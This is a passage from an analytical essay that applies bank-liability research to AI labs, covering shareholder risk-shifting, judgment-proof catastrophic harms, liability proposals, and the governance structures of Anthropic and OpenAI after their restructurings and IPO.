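| Any form of distress | 29% | +8.4 points |
| Closed for good | about 15% | +3.1 points |
| Another bank took it over | about 9% | +5.9 points |
| Closed for a time, then reopened | 3.3% | −0.9 points |
| Raised new equity after losses | 2.1% | +0.7 points |

Banks with limited liability had more distress in all eight pairs. Chance alone would produce an overall gap this large about 3% of the time. The largest difference was in takeovers, which Aldunate and colleagues count as failures. Most of the takeovers seem to have involved weak banks, because in 84% of the deals with suitable data, the buyer and the bank it took over together wrote down part of their shareholders' paid-in capital. But for a reader who doubts that a takeover is a failure, the smaller gap in permanent closures is better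 evidence.

The gap might also reflect worse recessions in the states with limited liability. Banks with a national charter had double liability in every state, so Aldunate and colleagues used them to adjust for local conditions. The estimated gap rose to 10 points but became less certain, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 10% of the time. Other state rules did not explain the gap either, although adjusting for all of them at once reduced it to a still sizeable 6.3 points. With only 12 states, it is hard to separate the effects of several rules.

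A risky bank might also have chosen a state charter to get limited liability. The researchers checked this by looking only at banks with too little capital to qualify for a national charter, and found that the gap was, if anything, larger.

These figures measure trouble in the Depression, not the risk that banks took before it. In 1928, the two groups had similar leverage and cash holdings. The banks with limited liability may have made worse loans, which their accounts would not have revealed, or they may have started gambling once losses used up their equity. Records from the time suggest that loans were a problem. The extra permanent closures happened mainly because borrowers had not repaid on time, and much less because of heavy withdrawals by depositors.

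Owners with double liability may instead have taken the same risks as other owners but tried harder to save their banks afterwards, to avoid paying the extra liability. A slightly larger share of their banks closed and then reopened, which fits this explanation because reopening usually required new money. If so, double liability still made failures rarer, but not by discouraging risk beforehand.

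### Evidence that disagrees

Esty (1998) had already linked limited liability to greater risk. According to Aldunate and colleagues' summary, the study covered 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri in the early 20th century, and those with limited liability had more volatile share prices and asset values. Volatility measures risk more directly than a count of failures does.

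Other results are less supportive. Grossman (2001) used state totals from 1892 to 1930 and found that limited liability was associated with more bank failures in normal times but fewer during banking crises, especially in 1930. By contrast, Goodspeed (2019) studied the period before 1863 and found that banks with limited liability were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 but, if anything, slightly less likely to fail in calmer years. Mitchener (2005) compared counties from 1929 to 1933 and found no significant link between liability and bank closures.

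Totals for a state or county can't separate the effect of the liability rule from the effects of other local conditions, such as falling farm incomes. The matched comparison of individual banks is therefore better evidence about the Depression than Grossman's or Mitchener's. It isn't conclusive, because Calomiris and Wilson (2004) also used data on individual banks and found the opposite of Esty's result. Among about 40 New York City banks from 1929 to 1933, those with limited liability had less volatile assets.

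Depositors may be the reason. Without insurance, they could lose their money, and they may have worried most where owners had the least to lose. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) found that banks with less shareholder liability lost more deposits in the Depression, and took this as a sign that depositors were restraining those banks. Aldunate and colleagues reply that those banks lost deposits because they were in worse health. Both explanations could be true. If the threat of withdrawals did restrain banks with limited liability, limited liability would have a larger effect where the state insures deposits.

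Double liability probably made failures rarer, but its effect seems to have depended on how closely depositors watched the banks. It was far from enough to keep banks safe in the Depression, when more than a quarter of the matched banks with double liability still got into trouble.

### New England bankers who married at the right time

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers who worked in the same region and period but had different amounts to lose. New marital property laws limited bankers' liability by reducing how much of a couple's wealth a husband's creditors could take, but only for bankers who married after a law came into force.

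Koudijs and colleagues studied New England banks from 1867 to 1880. Marital property laws limited the personal liability of bankers who married after the laws passed. Banks with such managers had more leverage, made more risky and fraudulent loans and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Bankers who had married more recently were probably younger, and inexperience could also lead to bad loans. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability the laws had reduced most, which is hard to explain by age alone.

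Besides risk-shifting, this result could reflect caution. A cautious banker may feel able to borrow more once part of the household's wealth is safe, much as someone with fire insurance may be willing to buy a wooden house. That banker isn't trying to profit at the depositors' expense, though depositors still end up with more of the risk. The fraudulent loans also suggest that personal liability can prevent plain dishonesty.

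The study concerns managers' own wealth, so it is weak evidence about distant shareholders. It does support a suggestion in a VoxEU column to make bank managers hold a stake without limited liability. According to the column, though, such a stake probably could not be large enough to prevent failures.

### Managers with large stakes and no deposit insurance

Calomiris and Carlson (2014), in *Corporate Governance and Risk Management at Unprotected Banks*, studied national banks in the 1890s, when the United States had no federal deposit insurance and banks could not count on other government help. Their shareholders also had double liability. If powerful owners always wanted more risk than other managers did, the banks whose managers owned the most shares should have been the riskiest.

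In the 1890s, banks whose managers owned more of the shares aimed for a lower risk of default. Among banks a century later, when deposit insurance was in place, Demsetz and colleagues found more risk at those with more insider ownership and low franchise value. Risk-shifting theory predicts this contrast, since the managers of the 1890s would have borne more of the losses and their depositors had more reason to be alert.

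However, managers with so much of their own money in one bank may be careful under any system. Banking also changed greatly between the 1890s and the 1990s. The comparison would be stronger if the same kind of bank had existed with and without insurance at the same time.

Large stakes made managers more careful about failure but not fairer to other shareholders. Managers who owned more of their bank paid themselves higher salaries and lent more of the bank's money to insiders. Their banks had fewer formal checks on management.

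Those banks kept themselves safe by holding more cash rather than more capital. Calomiris and Carlson give two possible reasons. Outside investors may have distrusted the insiders, which would have made it expensive to issue new shares. Managers with large stakes may also have been more tempted to shift risk, and holding cash could reassure depositors because cash is easier to check than the quality of a loan. On this account, managers were still tempted, but the threat of withdrawals discouraged them from acting on it.

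### Investors with both shares and bonds

Owners can also bear more of the losses by becoming creditors. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of a bank's shares and $30 million of its bonds. If a risky strategy would raise the expected value of the fund's shares by $1 million but lower that of its bonds by $2 million, the fund should oppose it, whereas a shareholder without bonds would support it.

*Dual holding and bank risk* (Bonini and Taatian, 2023) found that banks with investors who held both their shares and their debt had lower risk and performed better in the 2007–09 crisis. According to a seminar summary of the study, these banks made fewer risky investments and chose less risky lines of business. The effect was stronger at banks that were harder for outsiders to understand.

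This is the only test here of outside investors in the 2008 crisis who had more to lose if a bank failed. The result fits risk-shifting, but these investors chose their banks. A fund that has studied a bank and thinks it is safe may buy both its shares and its bonds, in which case the fund did not make the bank safer. The stronger effect at opaque banks fits either explanation, because a careful investor's research is most valuable there. Bonini and Taatian think that better information was part of the reason, along with less conflict between shareholders and creditors.

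The banks with these investors also had higher share returns, even after adjusting for risk. In a crisis, one would expect that of banks that had made fewer dangerous bets. If their returns were also higher over many ordinary years, that would suggest the bets these investors discouraged were bad for shareholders too, which fits short-term pressure or misjudgment better than risk-shifting.

### Why the other readings survive

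Owners with more to lose also have more reason to look for mistakes, so evidence that their banks are safer does not rule out shared misjudgment as an explanation for risk-taking. A shareholder with double liability might have questioned a loan that one with limited liability never examined, even if neither wanted to leave losses to anyone else. The New England result is ambiguous in the same way, although a fraudulent loan is hard to describe as an honest mistake.

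Double liability could also reduce short-term pressure, because some sellers remained liable after selling their shares. But stock market pressure is unlikely to explain why state-regulated banks in the Depression study failed more often under limited liability. Most of these banks were small and local, and few of their owners can have followed a share price daily.

Most of these studies compare owners who bear different shares of the losses, without also comparing strong and weak owners. To test whether risk-shifting explains the effects of shareholder power, a researcher would compare banks with strong and weak owners under both limited and double liability. If the theory is right, strong owners should add risk under limited liability and add less, or even reduce it, under double liability. Laeven and Levine's comparison of countries with and without deposit insurance comes closest to this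 design, and Anginer and colleagues' results for large banks are consistent with theirs. Together with the 1890s evidence, these findings make it likely that risk-shifting partly explains why shareholder power was associated with risk, but they can't establish how much of the association it explains.

### The end of double liability

Wilson and Kane (1996) argued that double liability worked less well once banks had many small shareholders. Somebody with ten shares might owe $1,000 if the bank failed but had almost no influence over its loans. Making owners pay for a bank's losses can change its decisions only if those owners can influence them.

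Double liability also became unpopular during the Depression, when many shareholders who had never helped run a bank received demands for money while already in financial trouble. Their resentment grew into a political movement against the rule. Lawmakers repealed it soon after 1933, when federal deposit insurance and closer supervision seemed to make it unnecessary. According to Aldunate and colleagues, the legal scholars Macey and Miller later called this change a "wrong turn" because deposit insurance protected depositors but left owners with less to lose.

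## Who would pay for a disaster caused by an AI lab

The shareholders of an AI lab have ordinary limited liability, so the first premise of the risk-shifting argument holds for labs as well as banks. The second premise is that creditors and deposit insurers don't fully charge a bank for the risk it adds. This premise needs restating for labs, because most of the people a lab could harm have never lent it money.

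### Victims as unwilling creditors

Lawyers call a person or firm "judgment proof" if it can't pay all the damages a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000. The other $70,000 falls on the victims, so the person has no financial reason to take it into account.

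Shavell's corporate example was an electric utility with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear power station capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the station when it shouldn't. If it does build, it may also spend too little on safety. Suppose it spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. The best choice for everyone together minimises

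x + p(x) × H

A utility that has to pay for any accident, but whose assets A are smaller than H, instead minimises

x + p(x) × A

In Shavell's model, a firm with very few assets takes no care at all, and care increases as assets grow.

A lab's shareholders are in a similar position to a bank's. If a lab with no debts is worth V and owes damages of H, its owners keep max(V − H, 0) and its victims are left with max(H − V, 0) in unpaid damages. These are the formulas for a bank's equity and its guarantor's loss, with damages in place of debts. The victims are in effect creditors who never agreed to lend, so they can't protect themselves as bondholders can, by paying less for the bonds of a firm they expect to take more risk or by not buying them.

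This also means that a lab can shift risk onto others even if it has no debts, because it can do more harm than it can pay for. A bank with no debts has no creditors to leave with a loss.

Investors at least receive warnings. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus contained little about the risks to everyone else.

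### An invented release decision

Suppose a lab worth $800 billion is deciding whether to release a new model. The release has a 98% chance of adding $50 billion to the lab's value and a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. If it causes the harm, the lab is liable for all of it, pays what it can and then fails. These numbers are invented, but the size of the lab is realistic. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

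| Billions of dollars | Release goes well (98%) | Disaster (2%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +50 | −800 | +33 |
| Victims | 0 | −4,200 | −84 |
| Everyone | +50 | −5,000 | −51 |

The owners expect to gain $33 billion (49 − 16), so they favour the release. Everyone together, including the owners, expects to lose $51 billion (49 − 100). The owners would expect to gain if the chance of disaster were below about 5.9%, but everyone together would expect to gain only if it were below about 1%.

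The owners would also spend too little on safety. A precaution that cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% would be worth $50.5 billion to everyone together but only $8.5 billion to the owners. If it cost $20 billion, they would turn it down.

If the harm were only $500 billion, less than the lab is worth, the lab could compensate every victim, and its owners would bear all of the harm. Their expected gain would be $39 billion (49 − 10), the same as society's as a whole. There would be no risk-shifting, because the owners would want a release only when it was worthwhile overall.

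The example leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. If a successful release gave them more than about $52 billion of such gains, even the version with $5 trillion of harm would be worthwhile on average.

It also assumes that victims could collect the lab's full value, which is too generous. Most of that value is expected future profit, much of which would vanish after a disaster. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A lab worth $800 billion might therefore be unable to pay even $500 billion.

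### How much the labs owe

A typical bank funds about nine-tenths of its assets with debt, whereas the labs have relied mainly on their owners' money. OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic had issued convertible notes, a kind of loan that can turn into shares, but Mowshowitz says these had in effect already converted. If a new model fails to sell, the owners bear most of the loss, so labs have less scope than banks to gamble at their lenders' expense.

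However, both labs have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power. Dina puts OpenAI's purchase commitments at about $665 billion, none of which appears on its balance sheet as debt. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Anthropic must pay much of this even if customers hardly use its models. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion.

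These commitments resemble debt, because the lab owes a fixed sum even if business is bad. But a supplier that loses a customer can rent its data centres to someone else, so it would normally lose much less than the sum promised, unless the whole industry was in a slump. After a disaster, the suppliers' claims would compete with the victims' claims for whatever the lab had left.

AI labs' ordinary borrowing may soon grow. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that bankers were pressing both companies to get investment-grade credit ratings, which would open up the corporate bond market. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which also has an AI business, was already borrowing to buy AI chips, according to MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026). Lenders who take chips as security would normally have first claim on them, ahead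 of any victims.

A lab's owners owe some of the debt. The Japanese investment company SoftBank issued bonds to pay for its latest $10 billion investment in OpenAI (Sunil, 2026, *SoftBank launches $11 billion bond sale to fund OpenAI investment*). If OpenAI's failure bankrupted SoftBank, SoftBank's bondholders would share the loss.

### No deposit insurer

Nobody guarantees AI labs' debts the way the FDIC guarantees bank deposits. Lenders to a lab therefore have more reason than insured depositors to ask what it is doing, and in this respect labs face more discipline than banks.

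A deposit insurer has its own reasons to limit a bank's risk, although the FDIC did this poorly before 2008. No similar body acts for the public to limit the risk of an AI disaster.

Private insurers could help restrain reckless labs by charging them more, but they can cover only fairly small disasters. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that liability policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, the value US regulators use, that would pay for about 1,000 deaths. Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case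 AI disaster could be too big*).

Labs also have little reason to buy as much insurance as they can. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 of harm, they would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

### Harms that no court would assign to a firm

A bank's creditors have contracts that state what the bank owes them, but victims of an AI system have to show that a particular lab caused the harm and that the law makes it pay. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) supports making labs liable but lists several harms for which they would probably never pay. If people use AI to spread misinformation before an election, nobody is likely to have a valid claim against the developer. If one lab publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading labs respond by cutting corners, no court would hold the first lab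 responsible for what follows. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone or stopped the courts from working.

Owners may therefore escape costs that their lab could easily afford. Suppose the release in the example has a 20% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, but courts can trace only $100 billion of it to the lab. The release then has an expected gain of $20 billion for the owners but an expected loss of $60 billion for society as a whole.

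Who pays also depends on whether victims have to prove carelessness. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing. Shavell points out that this can make even a judgment-proof firm careful, because proper care frees it from all liability. But a court can apply the rule well only if it knows what proper care is, and Weil says that even the leading labs don't know how to build safe systems. He prefers strict liability for the most dangerous AI development, which would make labs pay however careful they had been. Courts would then not have to define safe development, but labs would lose the extra incentive that Shavell describes.

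### Whether the state would rescue a lab

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of the company's computing infrastructure. A government guarantee would have let OpenAI borrow more money at lower interest rates. After an outcry, Friar said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one leading lab failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

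Such a guarantee would have made labs much more like banks. The public refusal makes a rescue less likely but doesn't rule one out, since the government rescued banks in 2008 despite the 1991 law meant to discourage such rescues.

Sacks had a good argument, though. When a large bank fails, panic can spread to healthy banks, whereas a failed lab's customers could move to its competitors. The case for a rescue would be stronger if several labs failed together or the armed forces depended on the failed lab. Even then, a rescue might not benefit the owners. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions nationalisation as a risk, and the company is in court with the US government over the military use of its models. Lenders to a lab in 2026 have much weaker grounds to expect a rescue than lenders to Citigroup had in 2006.

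A government would almost certainly pay for hospitals and rebuilding after a catastrophe, whoever had caused it. That would move losses from victims to taxpayers without necessarily rescuing the lab's shareholders. The risk was already attractive to shareholders because they would not be paying those losses themselves.

### Why owners might still be cautious

The owners of a successful lab have a lot to lose, because most of its value lies in future profits. Franchise value of this kind seems to have restrained some banks. In the example, the owners of the $800 billion lab would refuse the release if the chance of disaster exceeded 5.9%. If the lab were worth only $100 billion, they would accept a chance of up to 33%. On this reasoning, the most valuable labs should be the most careful, and a struggling lab should worry the public more.

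Competition can undo much of this caution. Suppose that holding back the model would let rivals take $200 billion of the lab's value. The owners then choose between $600 billion if they wait and a gamble that leaves them with either $850 billion or nothing, and they would accept up to a 29% chance of disaster. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). Owners who believe this have less reason to wait, whether or not it is true.

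A lab's owners could also be victims of the disaster. Bank shareholders in 2008 could lose their money but were not in physical danger, while an AI disaster might kill a lab's owners and their families. Investors with shares across the economy would lose money on those shares too. Weil accepts that killing everyone would be bad for the people who ran the lab, but says they would not feel that harm as much as the deaths of eight billion people.

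This fear is probably weakest for mid-sized disasters. Harm of $5 trillion is far more than a lab could pay, but most of its shareholders would survive it, and many might live in another country. Personal danger should matter more in the most extreme disasters, but it has not stopped people who take it seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Musk has said that he held back for years and then concluded that advanced AI was coming whether he took part or not. Someone who believes that would expect to face the same danger after staying out, but would miss the profits.

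### Proposals to make labs pay more

One remedy is to require every lab to own a minimum amount of assets or carry liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that an asset requirement can shut out firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance encourages care only if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. If they can't, it can make the firm less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. No lab or insurer could cover a $5 trillion disaster. Even double liability would leave the owners in the example with an expected gain of $17 billion.

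In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a lab could not pay for a catastrophe, the other leading labs would have to cover the rest, with riskier labs owing a larger share. In the example, rivals worth $2 trillion in total could at most reduce the victims' unpaid losses from $4.2 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Friedman's comparisons are Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The largest labs might be able to pay for a disaster like Katrina, but all of them together probably could not pay for one like the pandemic.

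Under the simplest version of Friedman's plan, the other labs would pay only after the responsible lab ran out of money. That lab's owners would still lose everything in a disaster and still expect to gain $33 billion from the release, so the plan would make them neither more reckless nor more careful. It therefore relies on rival labs, which would have a strong reason to inspect one another and agree on safety standards. Banks already share the cost of failures through the FDIC, and this did not prevent the failures of 2008, although premiums then were only loosely tied to risk.

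Weil proposes to change owners' incentives by having courts award punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The lab would then pay, while it still had money, for the catastrophe it had risked.

Suppose the flaw that could cause the $5 trillion disaster also has a 20% chance of causing only a minor accident. To make the owners bear the victims' expected unpaid loss of $84 billion, a court would have to charge the lab $420 billion after the minor accident (84 / 0.2). On paper, the lab could just about pay. The owners' expected result would fall from a gain of $33 billion to a loss of $51 billion, the same as the expected loss for everyone combined, and they would cancel the release.

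Courts could not do this under present US law. Weil explains that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil thinks rough estimates would do, as long as they were not consistently too high or too low.

The harder problem is that some dangers may give little warning. If the minor accident had less than about a 10% chance of happening, the damages would have to exceed what the lab is worth, and it would be judgment proof again. At a 5% chance, they would have to be $1.68 trillion, about twice the lab's worth.

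## What the owners of AI labs can do and what they gain from it

The owners in the invented example expect to gain $33 billion from a release that is harmful on balance when everyone is counted. That incentive matters only if the owners can get the lab to make the release and its managers would otherwise have held back. The argument about banks assumes both, but neither assumption carries over easily to AI labs. Most investors in the leading labs have little or no say in choosing directors, and the people who run the labs may be more willing to take risks than the investors are.

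### The case for investors as a restraint

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) makes a detailed case for spreading the ownership of AI labs widely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. In Bostrom's model, one or more companies develop AGI under safety rules set by the host government, and people, funds and governments worldwide can buy shares in these companies. He describes this as an improved version of the present system and says he is not very confident in the view.

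He argues that AGI would affect shareholders' lives in ways unrelated to dividends, so he expects such a company to pay more attention to its owners' non-monetary interests than an ordinary company does. It could, for example, decline to sell a product that would harm them. Foreign governments that owned shares would also have somewhat less reason to join a dangerous race. Charities and state investment funds could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to buy their own.

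Bostrom gives governments the main responsibility for safety rules and does not expect investors to keep AI safe by themselves. He concedes that when several companies compete, one may sell a harmful product that another has turned down. He also acknowledges that the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, so influence would be very unequal. He replies that a project owned by the US government would exclude about 96% of the world's population.

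Becht and colleagues object to a similar division of labour in banking, where the usual view is that a bank should maximise shareholder value and leave regulators to protect everyone else. That division works only if the rules are close to ideal, and in practice they lag behind. The economist Maurice Clark wrote in 1916 of a "twilight zone", which Becht and colleagues take to be the period when an industry already understands a danger that the rules don't yet cover. AI is changing faster than banking did before 2008, so the gap between what the industry understands and what the rules cover is probably larger.

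Owning shares also gives people a reason to oppose safety rules. Bostrom wants powerful people to hold shares partly so that they will defend the companies against government seizure. But the same people would lose money if a safety rule delayed a profitable model.

### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November, and the public bought 1.127 billion shares, roughly 7% of the company, at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that contained its draft prospectus, sets out five classes of shares.

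| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all of them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
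| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the other three are elected by general vote. The founders' single share is enough to decide those three seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

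The largest outside investors have even less formal power. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no votes. Each would count as a large owner if its shares had voting rights.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give control to people who don't profit from the company. The trust has five seats for trustees, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis. Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the number of directors the trust could elect would increase gradually. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect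 four directors.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a good general governance body than one focused on AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus about who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

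Going public took formal power away from Anthropic's investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, explains that investors with preferred shares used to elect one of the seven directors but can no longer fill a seat with their own votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders' extra votes were meant to help protect them from outside shareholders. A month later, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change.

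### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's investors have no right to choose directors. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated mission and the interests of other people the company affects. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), special shares give the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors. These shares are called Class N, the same name Anthropic uses for shares without votes.

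The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", according to terms quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If everyone follows these rules, investors cannot push for a dangerous release through the board.

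The foundation may not be so independent. Transformer pointed out that the foundation and the company had almost identical boards, whose members largely deferred to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Since then Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has joined the foundation's board, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. But under OpenAI's usual procedure, an internal group advises on a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in.

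The foundation also has a lot to gain. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1% rise would add about $1.7 billion, roughly 40 times what the foundation gave away in grants that year. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

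Founders have long controlled two other companies with leading AI labs. Shares with ten votes each have given Larry Page and Sergey Brin a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg a majority at Meta.

### Where ordinary investors could force a change

At Anthropic, public shareholders would gain influence if the co-founders disagreed or left. If a majority of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if the number of co-founders in the founders' company, originally seven, stays below three for 90 days. Public shareholders could then decide who fills three board seats, but the trust would still fill the majority.

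OpenAI's shareholders may be able to remove a director but not choose the replacement. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, the foundation has an exclusive right to appoint directors but a non-exclusive right to remove them, which implies that someone else can remove them too.

Shareholders could also sue a public benefit corporation for failing to advance its mission, as Bostrom notes. Delaware law, which governs both companies, allows such suits only from shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Many funds could meet that requirement at Anthropic. But the law gives directors a lot of freedom to balance the different interests. Shareholders' own finances are among those interests, so an investor could also sue a company for being too cautious.

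Banks tended to take less risk where state law let directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders. This is some reason to think a public benefit corporation might be more careful than an ordinary company. However, the bank laws did not shift votes to a new group. It is also hard to know how much of a lab's behaviour comes from its legal form rather than from the people in control.

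Shareholders of listed companies can also propose resolutions. In February 2024 Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI, although more than a third of the votes supported it. The proposal would not have required Apple to change what it built. At Anthropic, a resolution supported by 80% of the public's votes would have only about 40% of the total, so it would fail if the founders opposed it.

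### Pressure without votes

Investors don't always need votes to put pressure on a lab, as the best-known case shows. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no right to reverse the decision. But Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned four days after he was fired, and most of the directors responsible left the board.

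The employees had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty to him. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. Investors and staff with shares worked together to protect a manager from the board, whereas shareholder power usually means the power of owners to control managers.

This is good evidence that a board can't easily use its formal powers against the people who supply a lab's money and labour. It is weaker evidence about disputes over safety, because according to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's models. Investors might have behaved differently if the board had shown them that a model was about to cause a disaster.

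Investors can also attach conditions to new money. SoftBank announced in 2025 that a planned investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI could fall to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to become more like a normal company, and it completed its restructuring in October. SoftBank did not gain control of the board, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained concessions that kept the nonprofit in charge.

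Anthropic's suppliers have similar leverage through their contracts. Zinner explains that these contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used this leverage to influence what Anthropic releases.

Documented cases of investors pressing a lab to be more careful are harder to find. Investors could hurt a lab that needs as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic by refusing to fund it. But one cautious investor achieves little if others are waiting to buy, because the shares go to people who are less worried about safety. In Anthropic's offering, the banks handling the sale used their option to sell 147 million more shares than planned.

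### Founders may be the bolder party

Bank managers have reason to be cautious, but lab founders are unusual managers. They chose to build a technology that some of them think might destroy humanity, and people who were more afraid of it may have chosen other work. Many also care about more than money. A founder who thinks the world will be safer if a careful lab leads may see delay as dangerous, because a less careful rival could take the lead. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

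If founders are bolder than investors, stronger shareholders could make a lab safer, the opposite of the result for banks. This is most plausible for financial risk. Zinner puts Anthropic's purchase commitments at roughly $900 billion, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. A nervous shareholder might want to cut that spending, which would also slow the development of new models.

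But an investor who worries about losing money on data centres doesn't necessarily worry about a catastrophe. The two concerns can even conflict, because once a lab has promised to pay for computing power, its investors need revenue from new models, and delaying a release for safety would increase their risk of losing money. In the earlier example, purely financial owners would approve any release with a chance of disaster below about 5.9%, whatever the founders thought.

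Both labs seem to be structured on the assumption that investors are the greater danger. Anthropic gave control of the board to people without shares, and the attorneys general required OpenAI's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety. These arrangements reflect the fears of lawyers and regulators and aren't evidence of how investors have behaved. Founders also benefit personally from any arrangement that protects them from shareholders, so their support for one is weak evidence that investors are the greater danger.

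The comparison with banks is therefore unreliable. Giving investors more power would partly replace the founders' judgement with a financial calculation that leaves out most of the people a lab could harm. This would make a lab safer if its founders were reckless, but more dangerous if they were willing to give up profits for safety.

### Founders and staff with shares

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, each stake was worth about $21 billion, and a 1% rise in the price would add $213 million. That gain from a 1% rise, known as the dollar incentive, is more than 400 times that of the median bank chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study. In that study, banks whose chief executives had higher dollar incentives did worse in the crisis.

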